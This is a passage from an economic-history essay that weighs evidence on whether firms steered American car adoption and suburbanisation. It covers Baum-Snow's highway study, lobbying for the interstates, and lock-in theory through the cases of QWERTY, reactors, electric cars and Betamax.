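But none of this is evidence about demand in the 1920s. The programme appeared 32 years after registrations had passed 23 million, so it cannot have influenced those purchases. A sponsor's slogan can also be true. Someone may have used the phrase before DuPont did, but that would not tell us much about demand either.

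### Did the cars come before the campaigns?

The timing of the growth in car ownership is hard to explain with Norton's account. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED table *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States* lists 458,500 cars in 1910 and 8.2 million in 1920, an average growth of about 33% a year. From 1920 to 1929, growth averaged about 12% a year.

Fast percentage growth from a tiny base does not prove much, but the absolute numbers show a similar pattern. The number of cars rose by 2.6 million between 1922 and 1923, the largest one-year increase of the decade. That increase came before the chamber's news service and the Los Angeles code, and nearly all of it came before the vote in Cincinnati. By 1923 the country already had 58% of the cars it would have in 1929.

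Norton's account is consistent with this for two reasons. First, his argument is about crowded cities, while the national table includes farms and small towns, where people had less reason to fight over street space. Second, motordom was largely trying to prevent speed governors and other restrictions that did not yet exist, and the table cannot show how many fewer cars city people would have bought if it had failed. Growth after 1923 might then have been slower, particularly in cities where speed was a car's main advantage over a streetcar.

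In Los Angeles, the traffic rules mostly came after cars had become common. At the end of 1919, five years before the city's new traffic code took effect, California had six times as many cars per person as Alabama. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the Automobile Club's campaign, admitted that it was not very hard to persuade people who were already "motor-minded" to accept pedestrian control.

Chicago officials resisted more. When Hayes's club blamed jaywalkers for accidents, the city coroner replied that speeding cars caused them, and joined the chief of police in a "war on speed" in 1924. Bottles and Norton may disagree partly because Bottles wrote about the American city where the car had the most support, while Norton's evidence comes from all over the country.

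### Other countries

Foreign governments often made cars more expensive. *Early 20th Century American Exceptionalism* (Cheng, Crucini and colleagues, 2019), which used records of American car exports to 23 countries between 1913 and 1940, found that tariffs and other trade barriers kept the fall in American prices from fully reaching foreign buyers, and that fuel taxes made cars more expensive to run. The United States also adopted the car faster than other countries before 1929, which *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2023) attributes partly to the success of the Model T, which Ford began to mass-produce in 1913.

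Both studies support the demand account in that people bought cars where cars were cheap. But they also show that governments could hold demand back, since policy raised the price of cars for foreign buyers but not for Americans. Lower prices and taxes may therefore explain some of what looks like an American taste for cars.

Neither study tests Norton's claim, which is about street rules rather than tariffs or fuel taxes. Americans were also richer than most of the people they were compared with. A better test would compare cities that had similar incomes and car prices but differed in whether they kept pedestrians' old rights. Cincinnati could have provided such a test if its voters had approved speed governors for cars.

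British streetcars also gave way to buses, and Slater reports that their ridership peaked in the 1920s, as it did in America. Far fewer British households than American ones had cars, so private driving can't have been the main reason streetcars disappeared in Britain.

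## What made American cities spread out?

American cities spread out mainly because travel became faster and cheaper while pay rose. The spread was well under way before General Motors invested in transit, and public road building sped it up after 1950. By the most careful estimate, new highways accounted for about a third of the central cities' decline relative to their metropolitan areas. Firms lobbied for those highways, but so did many others, and there is little sign that the firms decided which cities got the most.

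### Why land gets cheaper further out

Urban economists usually start from a model that William Alonso, Edwin Mills and Richard Muth developed in the 1960s. In its simplest form, all the jobs are in the centre of the city. People who live further out spend more time and money getting to work, so they will live there only if land is cheaper. Rents adjust until nobody would gain by moving. Where land is cheap, households use more of it, so density falls with distance from the centre.

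An invented town of 10,000 households shows what faster travel does. Each household earns $1,000 a year and, after commuting costs, spends a quarter of the rest on land. People in the 100-acre centre walk to work, while commuting from the 300-acre suburb costs $200 a year in fares and lost time. A suburban household therefore has $800 to spend, or 80% of what a central household has. Because land takes a quarter of spending, the two households are equally well off if rent per acre in the suburb is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of rent in the centre. The suburban household spends 80% as much on land at 41% of the price, so it has nearly twice as much land.

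Now suppose a new road cuts the cost of commuting to $80. The suburban household has $920 to spend, and its rent needs to be only 28% lower than in the centre.

| | Before the road | After the road |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the centre | 3,940 | 3,000 |
| Households per acre, centre | 39 | 30 |
| Households per acre, suburb | 20 | 23 |
| Yearly rent per acre, centre | $9,860 | $7,500 |
| Yearly rent per acre, suburb | $4,040 | $5,370 |

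In this example, the centre loses 24% of its households, even though tastes haven't changed and all the jobs are still there. Living near work is worth less than before, so central rents fall and suburban rents rise. The example keeps the amount of land fixed, but in a real town farmers at the edge would sell fields to builders, and the centre would lose even more people.

Higher pay alone may not make a city spread out. If wages doubled and people valued their time twice as highly, commuting would cost twice as much, the suburban household would still have 80% as much money as the central household, and nobody would move. Rising incomes spread a city only if the cost of commuting rises more slowly than pay, for example because richer people can buy a faster vehicle.

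In 1983, the economists Stephen LeRoy and Jon Sonstelie argued that only the rich can afford a fast new vehicle at first, so they move out while the poor stay near the centre and use something slower. Streetcars had this effect before cars did. The theory explains who leaves first, but it doesn't measure how much of the spread this effect accounts for.

### Cheaper cars and higher pay

One way to measure a city's spread is by how quickly density falls with each mile from the centre. In the forty-one metropolitan areas that were largest in 1900, density fell by about 56% a mile that year, 46% in 1940, 32% in 1950 and 21% in 1970. The rate changed fastest in the 1940s, when the country had almost no interstate-type highways.

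In *A Quantitative Analysis of Suburbanization and the Diffusion of the Automobile*, Kopecky and Suen (2010) estimated how much of the spread of American cities came from cheaper cars and higher pay. They added two vehicles to the standard model, a car and a slower, cheaper bus representing all public transport, and gave households different incomes. They chose the values they could not observe so that the model roughly matched car ownership from 1910 to 1970 and the spread of cities up to 1940. They found that the model then reproduced 60% of the spread between 1940 and 1970.

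The 60% figure looks a little high. In the 2009 working version by Kopecky and Suen, the real density gradient, the rate at which density falls with distance from the city center, dropped from 0.61 in 1940 to 0.23 in 1970. The model's gradient dropped from 0.56 to 0.38, which is 47% of the real drop. The 60% seems to come from measuring the model's drop from the real 1940 figure, which wrongly includes the gap that already existed between the two in 1940. "About half" would be safer.

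In the working paper's model, if cars had stayed at their 1910 price, the gradient in 1950 would have been 0.71 instead of 0.46, making the city much more compact. Stopping wage growth had a smaller effect up to 1950 but the biggest effect by 1970. This fits the history fairly well, since the quality-adjusted price of a new car fell by 88% between 1906 and 1970, and most of the fall came early.

Public transport hardly mattered in these experiments. When Kopecky and Suen held its cost and speed at their 1910 levels, the gradient in 1970 was 0.41 instead of 0.38. This is weak evidence that GM's dealings with transit companies were almost irrelevant to the shape of cities. Kopecky and Suen had little data on how fast transit was, so they used the speeds that made the rest of the model fit, which were 79 minutes a mile for 1930 and 30 minutes a mile for 1970. Walking a mile takes about twenty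 minutes, and a model in which transit is slower than walking is not much use for estimating what better transit would have done.

### A map from 1947

Comparing cities that got many highways with cities that got few is an unreliable way to test whether highways emptied the cities, because states built roads partly where people were already moving. A highway could be a result of suburban growth as well as a cause. Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, used an old map to get around this problem.

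In 1944 Congress told the federal roads commissioner to plan a national highway system that would connect the main cities and industrial centres as directly as possible, serve national defence and link to Canada and Mexico. The law did not mention local commuting. In 1947 the commissioner approved a map of 37,324 miles. A city in the middle of the country, with big neighbours on every side, got more roads on that map than a city in a corner, whether or not its residents wanted to move to the suburbs. Differences between cities in roads that come only from the map should therefore be nearly accidental, and Baum-Snow used them to isolate the effect of the roads.

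He counted "rays", limited-access highways that run from within a mile of the business district out to the suburbs. A highway that passes through a city counts as two rays. His sample was 139 metropolitan areas. He measured each central city within its 1950 boundaries because more than half of them later annexed land, which could make a city seem to grow when it had only absorbed its suburbs.

Each new ray cut the central city's population by about 9%, so a highway passing through cut it by about 18%. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of these central cities fell by 17%, while their metropolitan areas grew by 72%. To estimate what would have happened without the interstates, Baum-Snow multiplied the number of rays predicted from the map for each city by 9% and added the lost population back. By this estimate, the central cities would have grown by 8%. Highways explained about a third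 of their decline relative to the metropolitan areas around them.

The map passed the relevant checks. It did not predict which central cities grew or shrank between 1910 and 1950, before the roads existed. Cities that were growing fast in the 1940s ended up with more highways than other cities, but the map did not show more highways for them.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simple comparison of cities gives about 6% per ray, while using the map gives about 12% in the main estimate. If states had been building roads for people who were leaving anyway, the simple comparison should have given the larger number. Baum-Snow attributes most of the gap to suburban highways that his count of rays leaves out, which is plausible but hard to confirm. The 12% also depends heavily on adjusting for each city's size in 1950. Without that adjustment, the map gives only 3%, too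 small to distinguish from zero. The adjustment is reasonable because larger cities got more roads and also had more room to keep people within their boundaries.

The least reliable figure is Baum-Snow's estimate that central cities would have grown by 8% without the interstates. In the 100 cities more than 20 miles from a coast, a large lake or a border, the population fell by 26%, and he estimates that it would still have fallen by 4% without the interstates. So highways made the decline much worse, but most central cities probably would not have grown even without them.

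### Cities that shrank without interstates

Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008), in *Highway Penetration of Central Cities*, accepted that the statistics were careful but rejected the conclusion. They argued that people move to suburbs when they can afford to, and that highways mostly follow. Wendell Cox is a policy consultant who has written a book against anti-sprawl policies, and the other two were at the University of Southern California.

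Their first piece of evidence is timing. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Demographic Trends in the 20th Century*, the share of Americans who lived in suburbs rose from 7.1% in 1910 to 23.3% in 1950, though part of the rise came from the bureau redrawing its metropolitan areas at every census. The share in central cities also rose, from 21.2% to 32.8%, so the suburbs were mostly growing alongside the cities at that stage. But Demographia's *USA Metropolitan Area & Core Cities Population Trends*, from Cox's own website, shows that Philadelphia, Cleveland, St. Louis and Boston all lost people in the 1930s.

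Cox and colleagues also examined 42 western European cities that once had more than 400,000 people and whose boundaries had stayed much the same. All had shrunk from their peak by 1990. The 17 with a motorway into the centre lost about 0.7% of their people a year, and the 25 without one lost slightly more. Copenhagen, which had no motorway to its core, lost nearly 40% in total.

The comparison is crude because it measures each city from its own peak, so no city can show growth, although it is still striking that none of the 42 was at its peak in 1990. Baum-Snow (2008), in *Reply to Cox, Gordon, and Redfearn's Comment on "Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?"*, added that current maps show motorways to the centres of Amsterdam, Bremen, Genoa and a few others on the list, and that 19 of the cities peaked in 1970 or 1980, when some of the roads may already have been open. Europe's population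 also grew only about half as fast as America's, so its cities had fewer newcomers to replace the people who left. Baum-Snow accepted that other forces also drove people out of cities. His estimate is of the extra loss in cities that got more roads, so European cities that shrank without roads do not contradict it.

The critics had a better point about housing. Average household size fell by 22% between 1950 and 1990, so central cities would have needed about 40% more homes to grow by 8%. Baum-Snow replied that San Diego grew by 72% within its 1950 boundaries and that eleven other cities grew by more than 8%. Cox and colleagues suspected that such growth was mostly on empty land, as in the San Fernando Valley, which accounted for 60% of the growth of Los Angeles. Smaller households probably also explain some of the apparent flight from cities. A city that kept all its homes occupied but added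 none would have lost 22% of its people if its households shrank as much as the average, which is more than the 17% that central cities actually lost.

They also objected that by 2000 fewer than 10% of jobs in the largest metropolitan areas were downtown, so a fast road to the centre should not matter much. But in 1960, before most of the interstates were built, central cities had 61% of the jobs in the hundred largest metropolitan areas. In Baum-Snow (2019), *Urban Transport Expansions and Changes in the Spatial Structure of US Cities*, each new radial highway moved 14 to 16% of resident workers out of the central city but only 4 to 6% of jobs, as one would expect if many people moved out and kept driving in. The economist Redding also reports that the median share of people who worked in the county where they lived fell from 91% in 1960 to 61% in 2000.

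Kopecky and Suen cite estimates for two other causes. Robert Margo estimates that rising household income explains 43% of suburbanisation between 1950 and 1980, and Leah Boustan estimates that about 20% of the post-war movement was white households reacting to the arrival of black migrants from the South. The sum of these figures and Baum-Snow's third means very little, because the studies cover different years and measure different things. The causes also work together, since higher incomes helped people buy the cars that made the highways useful.

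### What did the lobbying change?

GM and its allies lobbied for roads. In 1932 Alfred Sloan, GM's president, set up the National Highway Users Conference, through which car, oil, tyre and trucking interests campaigned to reserve petrol taxes for road building. In 1954 President Eisenhower asked Lucius Clay, a retired general who sat on GM's board, to lead the committee on how to pay for the interstates. Eisenhower's defence secretary, Charles Wilson, had run GM until 1953.

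The highway's supporters did not get everything they wanted. In 1955 Congress rejected a plan by Clay's committee to borrow the money. The House also rejected a bill that would have paid for the roads with higher taxes on fuel, tyres and lorries, after trucking, tyre and oil firms campaigned against it. The act that passed in 1956 taxed those firms more lightly, enlarged the system to 41,000 miles and committed the federal government to pay 90% of the cost. The lobbying most clearly affected who paid, and some of the highway's strongest supporters seem to have delayed the system by a year by opposing the taxes.

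The lobbyists' influence on where the roads went is harder to find. Officials had settled most of the map by 1947, and the committee behind it ranked where people lived first, followed by factories, farms and expected post-war jobs, then military needs, and finally traffic between regions. Baum-Snow found that a city's size in 1940 predicted how many roads it got on the map, but its recent growth, the size of its non-white population and the schooling of its residents did not. If car makers had been directing roads towards cities that were ready to sprawl, one would expect some of those other factors to predict roads too. The 1956 act added some highways meant mainly for commuters, and the lobby had more room to influence those.

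The 1947 highway plan received very little federal money before 1956, and states that built parts of it relied mostly on tolls. Without the 90% federal share, many of the roads might have come much later or not at all. The highway lobby wanted that money, but so did the army, state highway departments and many mayors, and nobody can say with much confidence how Congress would have voted if GM had stayed silent.

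Even if lobbyists were entirely responsible for the interstates, Baum-Snow's estimate suggests that those highways caused at most roughly a third of the central cities' relative decline. The estimate does not cover the ordinary roads that petrol taxes had been paying for since the 1920s, and the street rules that motordom had already won made all of these roads more useful. The lobbyists' intentions don't fit the steering story neatly either. Many engineers and officials expected urban freeways to relieve congestion and revive downtown, and would have been dismayed by an 18% loss of residents.

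Mortgage insurance may explain some of the rest. From 1934 the Federal Housing Administration insured lenders against losses on home loans, which helped make long loans with small deposits normal. Its rules favoured new suburban houses and marked down neighbourhoods where black people lived. The timing fits, because density gradients fell most steeply in the 1940s and Kopecky and Suen's model reproduces less than half of that fall. But that decade also had a severe housing shortage and a large migration of black southerners to northern cities, and the size of the unexplained part doesn't show which of these factors caused it. In any case, builders, lenders and estate agents had a more direct interest in the programme than car makers did.

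Zoning was even more local. Councils wrote the rules on lot sizes and apartments, usually while homeowners watched closely. Those rules kept many suburbs at low density after developers had built them. Car makers benefited, but that is not evidence that they wrote the rules.

### Residents who stopped roads

Highway builders met little opposition when they started on the interstates in 1956, but that changed once people in crowded neighbourhoods saw what freeways did to nearby streets. In January 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors stopped further freeway construction, which left the Embarcadero Freeway permanently unfinished. In New York, the writer Jane Jacobs and her neighbours helped defeat the Lower Manhattan Expressway. Protests spread to at least 50 cities. A short-lived survey by the U.S. Department of Transportation counted 123 "freeway revolts" between October 1967 and June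 1968.

Organised residents could beat a state highway department that had federal money for nine-tenths of the cost and the support of the car, oil and construction industries. New federal highway laws in 1962 and 1966 helped the residents. Their victories are good evidence that the road lobby did not simply impose its plans on cities.

The survey is weaker evidence that the revolts changed how far cities spread, because it counted protests, and many of them failed. By 1990 the country had built almost all of the 1947 plan. But each extra planned ray led to only about half an extra built ray, and Baum-Snow interprets this as a sign that cities with many planned roads sent some of them around the centre. Protests may have contributed to that. A road that one neighbourhood kept out could also end up in another with fewer lawyers to fight it.

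The revolts also came late. By the time most of them began, the majority of American households owned a car and the suburbs had nearly as many people as the central cities. Stopping a freeway could save a neighbourhood from demolition, but people who had already moved to the suburbs could keep living there without it.

### The streetcar's outline in Los Angeles

Streetcars dominated transport in Los Angeles County from the 1890s to the early 1910s, and development followed their lines. Brooks and Lutz (2019) found in *Vestiges of Transit* that density in the county still follows those lines, and that the effect has not faded since the streetcars disappeared.

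A new streetcar line made the land beside it easier to reach from downtown and so more valuable, and owners built more on it. In the plain-language article *Why Millions of Angelenos Live According to the Plan of an Extinct Transit System*, Brooks and Lutz describe the result near the corner of Westwood and Santa Monica boulevards. Shops line the boulevards, blocks of flats stand behind them, and single-family houses begin a little further away.

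Buildings wear out, so something else must have kept the pattern in place for so long. Brooks and Lutz point to land-use regulation, which they treat as both a result of the streetcars and a reason their effect persists. Presumably councils allowed flats and shops where they already stood and made them hard to build elsewhere. An owner near a vanished line could then replace an old block of flats with a new one, while an owner half a mile away could not build one. The theory of path dependence deals with how far such early choices can determine later ones.

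Streetcar companies probably built some lines close to downtown along the best routes, through places that would have been dense anyway. That explanation is less convincing for Henry Huntington's lines across open country, where the railway came first and the neighbourhood followed.

These findings also limit how much the loss of the streetcars can have changed the shape of Los Angeles. The neighbourhoods that grew up along the lines stayed relatively dense after buses replaced the streetcars. Most of the low-density growth was on land the streetcars had never served well, where newcomers arrived by car.

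## When does an early lead become permanent?

An early lead becomes permanent when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, until even people who would have preferred a rival adopt it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It is the main reason to think that a firm could decide which technology wins by acting early, and that the result would outlast its efforts. It also produces path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and tastes. The flats that still stand along the old streetcar routes of Los Angeles are one example. In the cases economists have studied most closely, though, governments and infrastructure usually did more than any one firm's plan to settle the outcome.

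### Arthur's model

In 1983, the economist W. Brian Arthur wrote the first version of the standard theory of lock-in. Four leading journals rejected it over the next six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), describes a contest between two new technologies, A and B.

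People come to the market one at a time, and each must pick a technology and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but nobody can predict the order in which they will arrive. A technology is also more useful to each person the more people have already chosen it. Makers may learn from experience and improve the design, or users may benefit directly from one another. For example, the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge the more connecting railways use it.

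Suppose A's supporters value A at 10 and B at 8, and B's supporters value them the other way round. Each past user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. At the start, everyone picks their favourite. Once A has 30 users and B has 5, a supporter of B gets 11 from A (8 plus 3) but only 10.5 from B (10 plus 0.5), and so chooses A. A then has another user, so the next supporter of B has a stronger reason to choose it too.

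The tipping point is a lead of 20, which is the difference in tastes (2) divided by the gain from each user (0.1). Once A's lead passes 20, every new user picks A. Until then the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses the standard mathematics of such bets to calculate the odds. From a level start, each technology has an even chance of locking the market, which takes 441 arrivals on average. If A leads by 7, its chance is two in three.

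Arthur (1983) concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that even someone who knew everyone's tastes and payoffs could not predict which technology would win, and that the winner might serve people less well. Once the market had locked in, a small subsidy to the losing technology would have no effect, but a large enough one would swing the whole market to it. In one of his examples, if road and rail freight both get cheaper as traffic grows, a well-timed lobbying campaign could tip a country towards one of them.

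Lock-in is not inevitable. If the gains stopped after 15 users, they could add at most 1.5, too little to outweigh a difference of 2 in tastes, and the two technologies would share the market. Some technologies even become worse value as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive because builders use the best dam sites first. Transit vehicles probably fell in between. Bus makers learned from each sale, but on Guernsey's cost curves the motor bus, the trolleybus and the streetcar were each cheapest over a different range of traffic, which works against a single winner.

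### What a lead costs

Arthur's first version left out firms altogether. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price, so nobody can act strategically.

Suppose A has an owner who makes up the difference for every supporter of B who arrives. The first payment is just over 2 points, and the next is 1.9 if A has gained a user in the meantime. The payment falls to zero once A leads by 20. Even if the first 21 people all preferred B, the payments would total about 21 points, roughly what A's first two supporters get from using it. Since about half would have chosen A anyway, an owner who could tell the two groups apart would expect to pay about 10.5. Everyone who came later would choose A without any payment.

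Winning back a market costs more the longer an owner waits. Suppose A now has 200 users and B has none, and B's owner tries to win the market back in the same way. If both kinds of people again arrive equally often, the payments would total about 2,030 points, nearly 200 times what A's owner spent.

A newcomer could also try to win by being better than A. How much better it must be depends on whether its users can benefit from A's existing users, as someone with a new telephone can call people with old ones.

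| What a newcomer must be worth on its own to beat A | To A's supporters | To B's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has chosen A | more than 10 | more than 8 |
| After 200 adoptions, not compatible | more than 30 | more than 28 |
| After 200 adoptions, half the benefit shared | more than 20 | more than 18 |
| After 200 adoptions, fully compatible | more than 10 | more than 8 |

Without compatibility, the newcomer has to be about three times as good as A was at the start. With full compatibility, B would win back its old supporters even without improving. An incumbent therefore has good reason to keep its product incompatible with everyone else's. Compatibility helps less if A's advantage comes from what its makers have learned, because a newcomer needs that know-how too. The 1965 settlement that made GM license its bus technology dealt with that kind of advantage.

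Arthur notes in the published version of his paper that lock-in can get worse when people try to foresee what others will choose. A firm that convinces buyers that its technology will win may be able to gain a lead without paying many of them to adopt it.

The low price of 21 points depends on nobody bidding for B. Liebowitz and Margolis, economists who doubt that markets often lock in bad technologies, have emphasized this point. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) takes up another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes. A gives its first user 10 and B gives its first user 4, but B improves faster and catches up after 30 users. People who consider only today's payoff always choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that an owner of B would pay the early users and recover the money from later ones. They calculated that with 100 expected users, A's owner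 could afford to spend up to 1,450 and B's owner up to 2,090.

The second figure, 2,090, looks too high. If B's payoff rises steadily from 4 and matches A's at 30 users, 100 users of B gain 1,750 in total, and 2,090 is the total for 110. B's owner could still outbid A's owner, and on the same numbers would need to spend only about 90 to get B started if A's owner did not respond. But B's owner needs money at the start and a way to collect the gains later. In the 1930s a transit company that could barely pay its debts had neither, whereas NCL's suppliers had cash and ten-year contracts.

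### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the keyboard layout, which David (1985) introduced to economics in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, jammed when the typist hit certain keys in quick succession. He spent six years rearranging the letters to reduce the jams. The firearms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the QWERTY layout.

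Remington's lead was small, since the United States cannot have had many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, which did not need QWERTY. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, which put ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words in the home row, where the typist's fingers rest. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

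David attributed this to touch typing, which typists first developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices had, so each purchase of a keyboard and each lesson on it made further ones more likely. Typists found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout that typists knew. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His main evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

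Dvorak once suggested that typewriter makers had conspired against his keyboard because faster typists would need fewer machines. David set this aside as an unpromising explanation. In his account, a system of machines, typists and schools that nobody designed kept QWERTY in place, so the founding case of lock-in did not involve steering by incumbent firms.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They retold the argument for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason. They had searched library after library for the navy study before finding a copy in the attic of the Vermont farmhouse where Dvorak International had its headquarters.

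The navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard was poor. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others took extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the report measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone hid almost half of the QWERTY group's gain. Correcting for that would raise the gain to perhaps 50%, still below 75%, although the Dvorak group also had unusually good dexterity scores. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and was the navy's leading expert on time and motion, and one later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

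That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the federal government in the mid-1950s. Ten typists who switched to a Dvorak keyboard needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. Strong then continued training them alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the Dvorak group improved more slowly. The government had announced in January 1956 that it would consider changing its typewriters, and a few months later it decided to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

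Strong's results make the ten-day claim very hard to believe. They are weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn, because everyone in the test already knew QWERTY, and under David's theory trained typists are the people who would keep using it. A small 1973 study at Western Electric found typists 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. If that is about right, Dvorak may be slightly better, but not by enough for anyone to bother switching.

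QWERTY was not arbitrary either. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was close to the best solution to the jamming problem that its designers could have found in 1873, though the problem was temporary. Rival keyboards also had a fair chance. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many typing contests in 1888 and 1889, and in one demonstration a champion on a non-QWERTY machine typed 142 words a minute for five minutes.

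Later laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets in 2009 and found none that stayed with the inferior product. But typists stayed with QWERTY because switching meant giving up years of training, and people in an experiment have no such training to lose.

### Three degrees of path dependence

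Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past constrains the present, but they object that writers use evidence for a weak kind of path dependence to support a much stronger kind. They therefore divide path dependence into three degrees.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A city that picks one of two equally good track gauges will keep it for decades. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. A town that laid new track in 1912, before motor buses worked well, may have regretted it by 1930. Only third-degree path dependence involves a mistake, in which people fail to take a better path even though someone knew, or could have found out, that it was better and there was a practical way to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such a mistake "remediable" and say that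 nobody has convincingly documented one that markets have sustained.

This test includes the cost of switching. If every video owner would gain from a different format, but organising the switch would cost more than the gain, staying put is not an error. Transit companies in the 1930s are a difficult case, because many were too poor to buy the electric vehicles that Bianco thinks would have been cheaper in the long run. If no lender would have taken the risk, the choice was second-degree at worst. If a sensible loan was available but, for example, a supply contract ruled out electric vehicles, the choice was closer to third-degree.

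David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, thought this reasoning was circular because the sceptics assume that somebody would already have profited from any large improvement, and so conclude that none exists. He asked why defenders of the market's choice should not have to show that it was nearly the best available. Both sides have a point, but nobody can measure the value of an alternative that was never adopted, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

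The dispute matters less to the question of steering, though. A firm that tips the market toward one of two equally good technologies has steered it just as surely as a firm that imposes a bad technology, and has also decided who collects the profits. Liebowitz and Margolis test whether the public lost by the outcome, but a firm can change the outcome without the public losing anything.

David's reply also clarified what he meant by a historical accident. Even when a powerful organisation chooses a technology deliberately, a consequence that interests us now counts as an accident if the organisation gave it little thought. If GM pushed diesel buses only to sell more of them, and this made cities more dependent on cars, David would call that increased dependence an accident.

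### A submarine reactor

Nuclear power fits David's description well. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990) writes in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that specialists considered other designs better. He attributes light water's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and spent heavily developing it for submarines.

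The navy wanted a compact reactor that would fit inside a hull and was not concerned with the cost of electricity on land. When power companies began to order reactors, light water was years ahead. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both built reactors for the navy, added to that lead from 1963 by selling power companies complete plants at fixed prices. They lost a great deal of money on these plants, much as A's owner pays the early users in the example. The firms probably helped to make permanent a lead that the state had created.

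Light-water reactors never displaced every other design. France dropped its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water in 1969, but Canada kept building heavy-water reactors. It is hard to prove that the losing designs would have been better, since no one spent as much on improving them. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that such claims about what might have been can be neither proved nor refuted.

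### The electric car and the power grid

In 1900, about a fifth of the cars American makers built ran on petrol and the rest were electric or steam, but by 1910 petrol cars dominated. Arthur's first paper attributed this to small events, such as a few petrol models briefly outperforming the steam cars of the late 1890s. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) used data on more than 36,000 American car models to estimate why manufacturers chose one kind of engine over another. They concluded that a larger cause, the slow spread of electricity supply, had a key effect.

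Taalbi and Nielsen explain in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* that early electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance. In the 1910s, electric cars had an average range of about 90 miles on one charge. But they were hard to charge at home, because private power companies found households unprofitable, and in the early 1930s most homes still had a poor electricity supply or none. By the time the federal government began paying for rural power lines, car makers had long since committed to petrol.

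Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a country in which the grid had spread at the same pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. That would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, particularly in big cities. In *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary on the study, Bakker (2021) puts the electric share at 68 to 79% if the grid had spread 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely result would have been a split, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

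The simulation's grid, 20 years ahead of the real one, would have had to begin in the early 1860s, since Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Nobody in the early 1860s could build a practical generator for the job. A more modest version, in which governments extended power lines to ordinary homes in the 1910s instead of the 1930s, is easier to imagine but would have come after petrol cars had taken over. Recent data support the general finding that early infrastructure matters. The MIT Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research found that the first charging stations in an area have a lasting and growing effect on how many people there buy electric cars, while each new charger matters less as the network grows.

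No car maker seems to have steered this contest. Power companies had the most influence, but they were avoiding unprofitable customers and had no stake in petrol.

### Sony loses its lead

Sony had an early lead in home video recorders and plenty of money, but it still lost. It began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. It offered the format to its rivals Matsushita and JVC, hoping to make it the standard, but they chose JVC's own format, VHS.

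Betamax and VHS differed mainly in the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one as small as a paperback, which at first held an hour of recording, while the larger VHS cassette held more tape. In the summer of 1977 the American company RCA began selling a $1,000 VHS machine that could record for four hours. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines under its own name, cut its price to $996. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

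Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Betamax, often cited as the better product that lost, generally had no better picture than VHS, and that most buyers cared more about longer recording. Sony's early lead might have locked the market if the products had been equal, but it gave way to a moderate improvement. In the numerical example, a lead of 30 is enough to lock the market but adds only 3 points to A's value. If B then improves by more than 1 point, it wins back its own supporters, and if it improves by more than 5, it takes everyone. Sony's lead was also small compared with the number of people who had yet to buy a recorder.

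The American street railways had a much longer lead over the motor bus and drove most of the jitneys off the streets, but they also lost their lead. In both cases the rival improved quickly, while the incumbent's lead was worth little to the customers it most needed to keep.

### Who decides what gets improved?

In Arthur's model every user adds the same 0.1, but in practice somebody chooses which technology to improve. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argued in *Directed Technical Change* (2002) that research goes where it earns the most. A large market attracts research because an inventor can sell each improvement to more buyers. But improvements that save something scarce and expensive are worth more, which can pull research the other way.

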